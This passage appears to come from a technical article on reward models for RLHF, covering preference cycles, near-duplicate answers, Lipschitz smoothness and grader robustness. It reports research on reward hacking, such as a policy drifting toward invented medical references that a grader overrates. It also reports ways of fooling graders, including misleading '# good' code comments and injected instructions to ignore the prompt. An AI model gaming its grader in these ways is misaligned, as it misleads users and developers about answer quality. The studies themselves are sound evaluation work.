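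$$\tfrac12\,\big[0.9 - \sigma(r_C - r_A)\big] + \tfrac12\,\big[0.1 - \sigma(r_C - r_B)\big] = 0.$$

The two predicted probabilities must therefore sum to 1. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, C's score must be halfway between A's and B's, with A's the highest.

Now suppose the developer samples B and C equally often and A almost never. The condition for B puts B's score 2.2 above C's. A beats B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, so by the same argument A's score must be halfway between theirs. The order is B, A, C, and A is now 1.1 below B.

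| Sampling of answers | Fitted order | Gap between A and B | Predicted chance that A beats B | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C almost never | A, C, B | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| A almost never | B, A, C | −1.1 | 25% | 90% |
| B almost never | C, B, A | −1.1 | 25% | 90% |
| All equally often | three-way tie | 0 | 50% | 90% |

The annotators are the same in every row, but A and B change places. With equal sampling, every answer wins half its comparisons on average, so all the scores are equal and the model appears to have learned nothing.

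A test on new pairs from the same distribution might not reveal the problem. If C makes up 1% of the sampled answers, about 4% of the pairs with two different answers include it. The fitted order is still A, C, B, with a gap of 2.06 between A and B. Most people prefer C to A and B to C, so this order contradicts the majority on both kinds of pair that include C. But its pairwise accuracy is 87%, compared with 90% for a perfect predictor.

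### Why smoothness doesn't remove the dependence

In this example, none of the fitted score gaps is large enough to bring the loss's curvature below 0.09. The best scores are unique up to an added constant, and gradient descent with a small enough step size finds them. Smoothness helps training reach these scores, but the sampling distribution determines which scores minimize the loss.

Another smooth loss would have the same problem. For each pair, one gap between the two scores minimizes the expected loss. If a set of scores can produce all these gaps at once, the weight on each pair doesn't affect the gaps the model learns. Otherwise, training has to balance the loss on one pair against the loss on another, weighting each pair by its frequency.

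NormBT's weights leave the target scores unchanged only if some set of scores fits all the preferences. Otherwise, NormBT makes close pairs count more in determining those scores, which the developer may or may not want.

### Near-duplicate answers

A dataset's effective sampling distribution can change unintentionally. Language models often write many similar answers, and each one counts as another opponent in the pairwise comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a copy of one answer can change which of the other answers scores highest.

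The paper's example has three types of annotator, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The answers here are named after the topics in the paper's later experiment, which are ways of describing Paris.

| Answer | Score from type 1 (40%) | Score from type 2 (30%) | Score from type 3 (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Art | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
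| Food | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Across all annotators, romance beats art 64% of the time, art beats food 64% of the time, and food beats romance 55% of the time. With equal sampling, romance has the highest average win rate at 53%, followed by art at 50%. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it, so adding a second, identical food answer raises art's average to 53.5% and lowers romance's to 51%. The fitted gap between romance and art goes from about 0.12 to about −0.10, although no annotator has changed their mind about either.

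Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights. In one illustration, the space is a square with side 1 and there are answers at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at (0.9, 1) reduces that weight to 0.025, and the near-duplicate gets a weight of 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

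They prove that a close enough duplicate changes the fitted scores by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof assumes that the annotators' true scores, not the loss, satisfy a Lipschitz condition, and that the observed win rates for all pairs match the true ones.

To test the method, the researchers had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and play the three types of annotator. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons covered romance, art and food, and the other added restaurants, which largely duplicate food. Adding restaurants changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under ordinary training, but each topic's average score stayed about the same when the weights were used. The researchers chose the annotators' preferences to match the theoretical example, so the experiment confirms the mechanism in text but does not show how often duplicates distort real reward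 models. They acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to the prompt may not separate so neatly by topic.

### The cost to users

Even with balanced sampling, the fitted scores may be far from the average of people's true scores. Procaccia and colleagues show this with two populations choosing between two answers. In the first, everyone scores the second answer 0.69 higher. In the second, half the people score it 6.9 higher and the other half score it 0.69 lower, for an average gap of 3.1. The second answer wins two-thirds of the comparisons in both populations, so no method that uses only the comparisons can tell them apart. The average gap in the second population can be arbitrarily large without changing the win rate.

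Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can reduce users' average utility. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(z)))$, where $\kappa$ measures how consistent users' choices are. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a user prefers an answer with utility 0 to one with utility 1 1% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy can achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations.

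If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.6$. In a bad case, 1% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.0043 from every answer except the special one. The special answer's average utility is more than twice that of any other. But the sigmoid flattens, so the minority's strong preference affects its win rate much less than in proportion, and every comparison comes out as a coin toss.

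RLHF can do much worse than this lower bound because of how the pairs are sampled. If developers draw the two answers independently and do not limit how far the policy may drift from its starting model, the distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 5.5 at $\kappa = 4.6$. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a drift limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The following numbers illustrate their construction.

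| Answer | Utility to 96% of users | Utility to 4% of users | Average utility | Chance of beating the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | |
| Passable | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Users prefer the passable answer to the niche one 70% of the time. But suppose each makes up only 0.1% of the answers sampled for comparison. Nearly all their comparisons are then against the popular answer, which the niche answer beats slightly more often than the passable one does, so the niche answer gets the higher fitted score. This is harmless if the policy can write the popular answer. But if the starting model almost never writes it and splits its output evenly between the other two, a tight drift limit may leave the policy with only those two to choose from. RLHF then moves the policy to the niche answer, which has a fifth of the passable answer's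 average utility. At $\kappa = 10$, with a smaller minority, the passable answer's average utility is more than 600 times the niche answer's.

The construction depends on a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and those the policy can write. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the distortion can still be exponential when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. They also prove that the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large at any fixed $\kappa$ if developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

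These are worst cases, and they assume that one person's utility of 1 is worth the same as another's. A developer who rejects that comparison has no average utility to maximise, but would still face the cycles and reversals.

### Learning a preference function

One option is to drop the score. Munos and colleagues instead train a model that takes both answers as input and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent a cycle because it estimates each win rate separately. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it predicts the share of people who prefer the first answer for any pair that can occur in the data, regardless of how often that pair was sampled.

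There may then be no best answer, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. In the 90% cycle, this policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

The equilibrium policy also responds gradually to changes in the population. In another of their examples, each of three groups of annotators has one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. When one group shrinks from 33.3% to 32.3% of the population and the others grow equally, the equilibrium probabilities become 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. A policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry score, fitted with equal sampling, puts all its probability on one answer and switches to another when a different group becomes slightly larger than the others.

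Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible distortion, 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.6$, for any sampling of pairs and any drift limit, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. In the example above, it would choose the passable answer, because it compares only answers the policy can write. It can't avoid the remaining loss, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about how strongly people feel.

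Because a preference function doesn't score answers individually, choosing the best of 100 may take up to 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 scores, and there may be no clear winner. Training the policy also requires a second policy to compare it with. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference function trained on finite data still depends on how the comparisons were sampled, because its estimates are worse where there are few of them. In their summarisation experiment, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the best version of their method beat an RLHF policy about 60% of the time. They don't claim this shows an advantage, because the two methods used different learned models, and the quality of those models may explain the result.

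### Reweighting the pairs

Weighting keeps the convenience of a single score. The score still depends on a distribution, but the developer now has to choose explicitly which one the weights should match. In the 90% cycle, equal weights for the three answers produce a three-way tie, and any other choice favours some answers over others.

The method of Procaccia and colleagues also needs a distance between answers and a definition of the space of possible answers. For the Paris experiment they used a 1,500-dimensional cube, and they acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. A second choice of space gave similar results. The method can also conflict with NormBT. Two programs that differ by one decisive error are close together, so the method would give them small weights as near-duplicates, whereas NormBT would give the pair a large weight. Which weighting is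 right depends on whether the distance reflects the differences that annotators care about.

Large weights on rare answers also waste data. If C makes up 1% of the sampled answers in the cycle and the developer reweights the pairs to imitate equal sampling, each pair that includes C counts about 50 times as much as a pair of A and B. A dataset of 80,000 pairs weighted this way has an effective sample size of about 6,900 by the usual formula.

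### Modelling groups of annotators

In the Paris example, each annotator type's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the cycle appears only when a developer pools the choices of all three types. Given enough comparisons, a separate reward model for each type would recover all the gaps in the table, regardless of how often each pair was sampled. Averaging the three models' scores would rank romance first, whether or not the options included a copy of food.

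To do this, the developer has to know which annotators belong together. Gölz and colleagues point out that unlabelled users cannot be sorted into groups if they contribute as little as one comparison each. The developer therefore needs either information about the annotators, which may raise privacy concerns, or many comparisons from each person. Each model also gets less data. A group with 30% of the annotators would supply about 24,000 of 80,000 comparisons.

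The developer still has to combine the groups' scores into one decision. Some methods maximise the average, while others maximise the score of the worst-off group, and these can favour different answers. Both require the scores to be on a common scale, which the comparisons don't provide. In an average, for example, a group that answers twice as consistently as another would count twice as much.

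## Do similar answers get similar scores?

A grader mostly scores answers that nobody has compared, and many of these are close variants of one another. Users would expect a reworded answer to get about the same score as the original. That expectation is about how the score changes with the answer, and the smoothness of the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### What the loss leaves open

The bounds on the pairwise loss limit how fast it changes with the score gap, not how fast the gap changes with the text. Training also evaluates the score only at the answers in the dataset. Suppose an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and in the only training pair $y = 1$ beat $y = 0$. Two possible score functions are

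$$r(y) = 4y \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(y) = 4y + 10 \sin(2\pi y).$$

Both functions have a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.018 on the training pair, but at $y = 0.75$ the first gives a score of 3 and the second gives −7. The network's architecture, starting weights and optimiser determine which one it learns. Real reward models probably don't oscillate this much, because they start from language models that already represent many similar texts similarly, but that comes from pretraining, not from the loss.

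Some training pairs require the score to change sharply between similar answers. If the score has Lipschitz constant $K$ under some distance between texts, the scores of two answers differ by at most $K$ times the distance between them. If two programs differ by one character and annotators prefer the correct one 95% of the time, fitting that preference requires a score gap of 2.9, so $K$ must be at least 2.9 per character. Training with the plain loss may produce this gap slowly, since it tends to give close pairs weak updates.

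### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Reward models, like the language models they are built from, are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. In a self-attention layer, a token's new vector is a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a matrix. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long.

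The proof is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number $x_i$. The output for token $i$ is then

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned constant. If $x_i = 0$, all the weights are equal, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

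The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative. With $a = 1$ and tokens at 0, 3 and −3, the derivative for the first token is 6.3. With tokens at 0, 30 and −30, it is 600. In the second case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to 28, because the token at 30 then gets 95% of the weight.

On bounded inputs, self-attention does have a finite constant. Transformers contain normalisation layers that rescale the vectors before they enter self-attention, so their length never exceeds some radius $R$ set by the network's parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive explicit bounds for this case. For masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, the constant for a text of $n$ tokens is at most

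$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (n + 1) + n}.$$

The matrix $A$ determines the weights, $V$ multiplies the average, and the norms measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector. If both norms are 1, $n = 100$ and $R = 21.5$ (a typical vector length in one of their experiments), the bound is about 8,000 for a single layer. Multiplying the bounds of 12 such layers gives about $10^{47}$, without counting the rest of the network. This is a valid limit on how fast a score can change, but it is too large to be useful to a developer.

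Castin and colleagues measured how strongly single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, respond to small changes in their input vectors, using extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In most cases this sensitivity grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so it doubled when the text became 16 times as long. This is slower than the $\sqrt{n}$ growth in the bound, which they did see for inputs constructed to be difficult. The pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, as its sensitivity could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on real text, apparently because its vectors were longer in longer texts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, links this sensitivity to attacks that change a few tokens to alter a model's output.

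*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting the theory to bounded inputs loses little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. This is true, but every score function on a finite set of texts is Lipschitz. If all scores lie between −20 and 20, and any two different texts are at least one edit apart, the score changes by at most 40 per edit. A grader that assigned scores at random in that range would meet the same bound, so a finite Lipschitz constant is no evidence of reliability. The size of the constant matters, and it depends on how one measures the distance between two texts.

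### Which distance between texts?

Edit distance counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose rewording a proof takes 200 edits and introducing a wrong sign takes one. Guaranteeing that the rewording changes the score by at most 0.5 requires a constant of at most 0.0025 per edit. The proof with the wrong sign then scores at most 0.0025 lower than the correct one, and the model predicts that annotators prefer the correct proof at most 50.06% of the time, so a constant this small is a defect in a grader of proofs. With a constant of 2.9, the score could drop enough to detect the wrong sign, but the guarantee would allow the rewording to change the score by as much as 580.

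Another option is to compute a vector for each text with a separate network, called an encoder, and compare the vectors. This handles paraphrases better but can miss small changes in wording that matter a lot. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the texts in a benchmark and used an encoder to check some of the results. They translated English texts into Spanish and back several times and required the result to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. In one of their published examples, an instruction to name two ocean species came back as a statement beginning "It names two animal species".

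A developer could also use the representation distance, which is the distance between the reward model's final vectors for two answers. The score's Lipschitz constant is then the length of the score layer's weight vector, which stayed close to 1 in the models that Hong and colleagues trained. But a grader with the same constant could still score two paraphrases 10 points apart if it placed their vectors far apart.

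Ideally, the distance between answers would reflect meaning, so paraphrases would be close together and a proof with a sign error would be far from the correct one. But computing such a distance for proofs requires knowing which proof is correct, which is what the grader is supposed to determine. Developers can instead make specific changes whose effect on quality they already know. The score should stay about the same after a harmless change and fall after a harmful one. Both tests are necessary because a grader that gives every answer the same score would pass the first.

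### Rewording a benchmark

Wu and colleagues transformed the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Nine of these transformations use templates, such as adding quotation marks or placing the preferred answer above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate noise that occurs in practice, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. The other nine are specific to code, mathematics or safety.

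The researchers tested 11 graders, most of them from the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. Seven return scores, and the other four, including GPT-4o, pick one of two answers. They mainly measured pairwise accuracy, because a transformation such as adding quotation marks might justify lower scores for both answers but shouldn't reverse their order. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after some of the transformations. The starting values differ because not every transformation applies to every pair.

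| Transformation | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 88 → 87 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 85 → 79 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 85 → 76 |
| Preferred answer placed above the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 88 → 85 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 79 → 59 |
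| Misleading comments (code) | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 69 |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of all 11 graders, by 7 to 16 points. Some of this drop may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the meaning. They were written by Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. Paraphrasing can especially easily spoil a pair that depends on one subtle error. Look-alike letters avoid this problem because a human reader sees the same text, even though the network receives very different tokens. With these letters, ten of the graders fell to between 51% and 63% accuracy, and only GPT-4o stayed well above chance.

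The mathematics result also points to a flaw in the benchmark. In RewardBench, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, Skywork 8B's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, while InternLM2's did not fall. Part of Skywork 8B's original accuracy therefore probably came from recognising the format.

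For code, the researchers added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Skywork 8B then chose the wrong program 78% of the time. But when both programs had "# bad" on every line, its accuracy stayed at 93%.

In the other results, most of the transformations change both answers in the same way, so accuracy can miss changes in the scores. If quotation marks lower both scores by 3, the order stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores considerably even though accuracy hardly moved. In best-of-N sampling, however, the candidates differ in style, and one may lose 3 points while its rival loses none. If rewording changes each score by at most $\delta$, it can't reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by more than $2\delta$. A developer could measure $\delta$ by rewording one answer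 at a time, and then treat gaps smaller than $2\delta$ with caution.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single answers, so the basic loss is the squared error of the rating $s$ instead of the pairwise logistic loss. For each answer $y$, Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and training minimised the average of

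$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$ in the main experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original RewardBench pairs and on the transformed ones.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Penalty, original | Penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
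| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the drop in Chat-Hard accuracy, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the transformed pairs is the better measure of quality because the original benchmark rewards overfitting. The results with swapped answer formats support this for mathematics. The penalty raised accuracy on the transformed pairs by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it by 2 in Safety, which the training data did not specifically cover.

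The extra data alone does not explain the gains. When the researchers added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original ratings, accuracy on the transformed pairs was lower than with the penalty in all four categories.

Training on paraphrases also helped with very different transformations. When the preferred answer was placed above the prompt, a model trained without the penalty was 28.2% accurate, and one trained with $\alpha = 20$ was 72.0% accurate. However, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 85.5% to 80.2%. The penalty also did little for paraphrases in Chat-Hard, where the drop in accuracy only shrank from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Paraphrasing may have changed the meaning of some of these subtle pairs, in which case a good grader should respond to the change.

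Adding this penalty to the pairwise logistic loss would also compress the gaps between answers that really do differ in quality. The ratings in HelpSteer2 fix the scale of the scores, but with comparisons alone, the model can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores. Halving them would cut the penalty to a quarter.

The evidence that the more consistent grader leads to better outputs is weaker than the evidence that it is more consistent. Wu and colleagues used it for best-of-64 sampling and also fine-tuned a language model on the answers it selected. Two language models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, compared the outputs with those obtained using the standard grader, and the consistent grader's outputs won up to 59% of the time. Among pairs of nearly equal length, they won 52% to 58% of the time according to Llama but 47% to 54% according to Qwen. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons,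 so the standard error is 3 to 5 percentage points. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so the grader may have picked up some of Llama's preferences.

### Penalising steep scores

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, apply a Lipschitz penalty to the reward itself. Their graders are vision-language models, which reward a simulated machine according to how well a camera image matches a written goal. For a window of states $s_i$ with rewards $r_i$, they divide both by their averages over the window, written with a tilde, and add the penalty

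$$\sum_{i \ne j} \left( \frac{|\tilde r_i - \tilde r_j|}{\|\tilde s_i - \tilde s_j\| + \epsilon} - 1 \right)^2.$$

A Lipschitz condition would penalise only ratios above some limit. This formula also penalises ratios below 1, so it discourages flat rewards and pushes the reward to change in proportion to the distance between states. Exact proportionality is often impossible. For example, if three states are all at distance 1 from one another, their rewards can't all differ from one another by exactly 1.

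In the main experiments, the researchers used this penalty only for MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill. The true reward rises with the car's horizontal position, so the distance between states is informative. They compared the learned and true rewards using EPIC distance, which ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour. The penalty reduced the EPIC distance from 0.31 to 0.23 but increased training time from one hour to two. The researchers had first trained the model on true rewards until it could roughly solve the task, so the result shows that the penalty can improve a partly working reward.

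In another task, a robot arm has to reach a target. Two positions on opposite sides of the target can be far apart and still deserve the same reward, so Koussios and colleagues judged the Lipschitz penalty unsuitable. They instead trained the model to give similar rewards to rotated images of the scene, which is similar to training on paraphrases, and included a contrasting image so that the rewards would not all become equal. EPIC distance fell from 0.34 to 0.31. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task where both methods apply, the symmetry-based method worked better than the Lipschitz penalty, and combining them gave no further improvement.

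For language reward models, the closest equivalent would be a gradient penalty, which adds the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the answer's token vectors to the loss. But text changes in jumps, and the penalty measures only the slope at each text. Suppose one coordinate $e$ of a token's vector is 1 for a plus sign and −1 for a minus sign, and the score is $3\tanh(5e)$. Swapping the sign changes the score by about 6, but the slope at either token is only about 0.003, so the penalty would be almost zero for both texts. That is fine for a wrong sign, which should change the score, but the penalty would also fail to discourage an equally large jump between two synonyms.

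Adversarial training can deal with jumps in score if it searches over actual rewordings, finds the one that changes the score most, and trains the grader to ignore the change. Wu and colleagues designed their transformations by hand, without targeting a particular grader, and they expect that searching for transformations that target a specific model would lower accuracy further. The search would need a reliable test of which rewordings are harmless. If the test accepted a changed sign as a paraphrase, training would teach the grader to overlook errors in proofs.

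### Smoothness from one token to the next

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* applies smoothness within a single answer. A reward model produces an output at every token, but standard training uses only the last one, so the earlier outputs are mostly noise. The paper's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, adds two penalties to the pairwise loss. One is the squared difference between outputs at adjacent tokens, and the other is the squared difference between each earlier output and the final score.

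These penalties needn't flatten the score, because training treats the later output in each difference as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Suppose half the possible continuations of an unfinished solution are correct and score 2, and the other half are wrong and score −2. The best output before the token that decides between them is the average, 0, and at that token the output still jumps to 2 or −2. In the paper's example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

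With modest weights on both penalties, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on complete answers as it was under the plain loss (92.5% compared with 92.6%). Its accuracy on only the first half of each answer rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. A separate experiment varied only the weight of the adjacent-token penalty.

| Weight | Accuracy, complete answers | Accuracy, first halves | Mean squared change per token |
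|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 |

At a weight of 10, the model lost more than five points on complete answers and did worse on first halves than at a weight of 3. A strong penalty on the earlier outputs can interfere with the final score because all the outputs share parameters, even though in theory the fixed targets protect that score.

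Smoothness along one answer doesn't imply that two similar answers get similar scores. A reward model's output could change gradually from token to token on each of two paraphrases, yet their final scores could differ by 5 points. Running reWordBench on these models would test whether the penalties also make the final scores more consistent.

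## How reliable is the grader once a policy is trained against it?

Developers usually collect comparison pairs from the language model before reinforcement learning changes it. After many updates, most of the policy's answers may be of a kind that annotators rarely or never compared. The grader's parameters haven't changed, but its average error can be very different because the average now covers different answers.

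The direction of this movement also matters, because an update raises the probability of any answer with a high score, whether the answer is good or overrated. Answers that the grader underrates become rarer, so those errors matter less as training continues.

### When a rare answer becomes common

Suppose a user asks for evidence on a medical question, and the starting model invents references in 1% of its answers. These answers have a true score of 0.3, but the grader gives them 0.8 because they look well supported. The grader correctly gives all other answers 0.6. If the grader is tested on pairs of answers from the starting model, only about 2% of the pairs will contain one answer of each kind, so the test would hardly reveal the problem.

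The learned gap of 0.2 in favour of invented references is enough to change the policy. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy invents references in 2.7% of its answers, rising to 89% with $\beta = 0.03$.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage that such a shift can do. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers behind the grader's training pairs, $D_\pi$ the distribution that the policy produces, and $e = \hat r - r^*$ the grader's error on an answer. All scores lie between 0 and 1. The average error under the policy is an average under the training distribution with each answer reweighted:

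$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\, e\right].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors, which gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

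The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 if the policy still produces the same answers as the starting model, and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were rare under the starting model. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the training distribution is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5^2} = 0.05$.

| Share of answers with invented references | Average learned score | Average true score | Average error | Coverage coefficient | Bound on error |
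|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.602 | 0.597 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 9.0 | 0.45 |

The learned score rises while the true score falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. The bound is almost exact in the last two rows because the policy has moved to the answers that the grader scores incorrectly. If the policy had moved just as far towards a rare answer that the grader scores correctly, $C$ would be the same but the error would be close to zero.

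Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. If 5% of the labelled prompts are about code but half of users' prompts are, the coefficient for prompts is 2.3. With a coefficient of 9 for the answers, the bound allows an error about 21 times the training error.

For long answers, the bound can become useless even when the policy changes little at each token. If the average squared probability ratio is 1.01 at every token, it compounds to about 145 over 500 tokens, and $C$, the square root of that, is about 12. At 1.02 per token, $C$ is about 141, and a training error of 0.05 gives a bound of about 7, even though the scores can differ by at most 1.

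Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the training error in the bound also usually can't be measured from preference labels, because it compares learned scores with true ones. It even includes harmless errors, such as a constant added to every score. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what data to collect than for certifying a grader. More comparisons from the old distribution can lower the training error, while comparisons of answers similar to those from the current policy lower $C$.

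### Constant accuracy, worsening policy

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) reports a case in which the grader's accuracy during training gave no warning of the shift. The study trained simulated robots using only comparisons. Each label recorded which of two runs did better from a given moment on. A critic, which is a network that estimates how well a run will go, learned from these labels.

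In one variant, the critic alone decided which actions to reinforce. This variant learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, but then its policy got steadily worse while the critic's pairwise accuracy stayed at about 0.67. After 3 million steps on HalfCheetah, a running task, its average return over ten seeds was 798. A method with no critic reached 1,481. A third method, which kept the observed comparisons and used a critic only to correct for differences in the robots' situations, reached 2,196. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the returns were 522, 1,881 and 2,114, in the same order.

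Yu's explanation is that the accuracy measured how well the critic compared situations, whereas the policy exploited the critic's errors about actions. Suppose a critic ranks situations fairly well but overrates one useless movement. Most test pairs differ much more in their situations than in this movement, so the error barely affects the accuracy. But the policy chooses its movements, and training leads it to the overrated one.

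The same could happen with a language grader if most test pairs differ in obvious ways and the policy changes something subtler. But the study used small networks in control tasks, and its critic estimated future success instead of scoring finished answers, so it shows only that this failure is possible, not how often it happens with language graders. A learned reward model did well elsewhere in the study. On HalfCheetah, it reproduced 99% of the comparisons, and a policy trained on it reached a return of 2,371. On LunarLander, it reproduced only about 70%, and the return was 205, compared with 262 for direct comparisons.

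### Random and systematic errors

How much a grader's errors affect training depends on whether the policy can learn a pattern in them. Hou (2026) tested this in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a grader program that checked the final answer. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on the exact verdicts, on verdicts with a random 10% flipped, and on a reward for using the required answer format regardless of correctness. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation.

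The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test questions after 80 training steps. The exact program judged the answers in every case. Hou also used each grader to pick one of the untrained model's 32 answers to each question in a separate set of 512.

| Grader | Accuracy after training | Share of the exact grader's gain | Accuracy when picking one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44.4% | 100% | 77.2% |
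| 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% | 53.1% |
| Format only | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% | 21.3% |
| No training or selection | 18.3% | 0% | 20.9% |

Where the table shows two figures, they come from two random seeds. The exact grader was run with only one seed, so a retained share of 106% means only that the flips did no measurable harm. The model trained on format used the right format 97% of the time, so its reward was nearly perfect.

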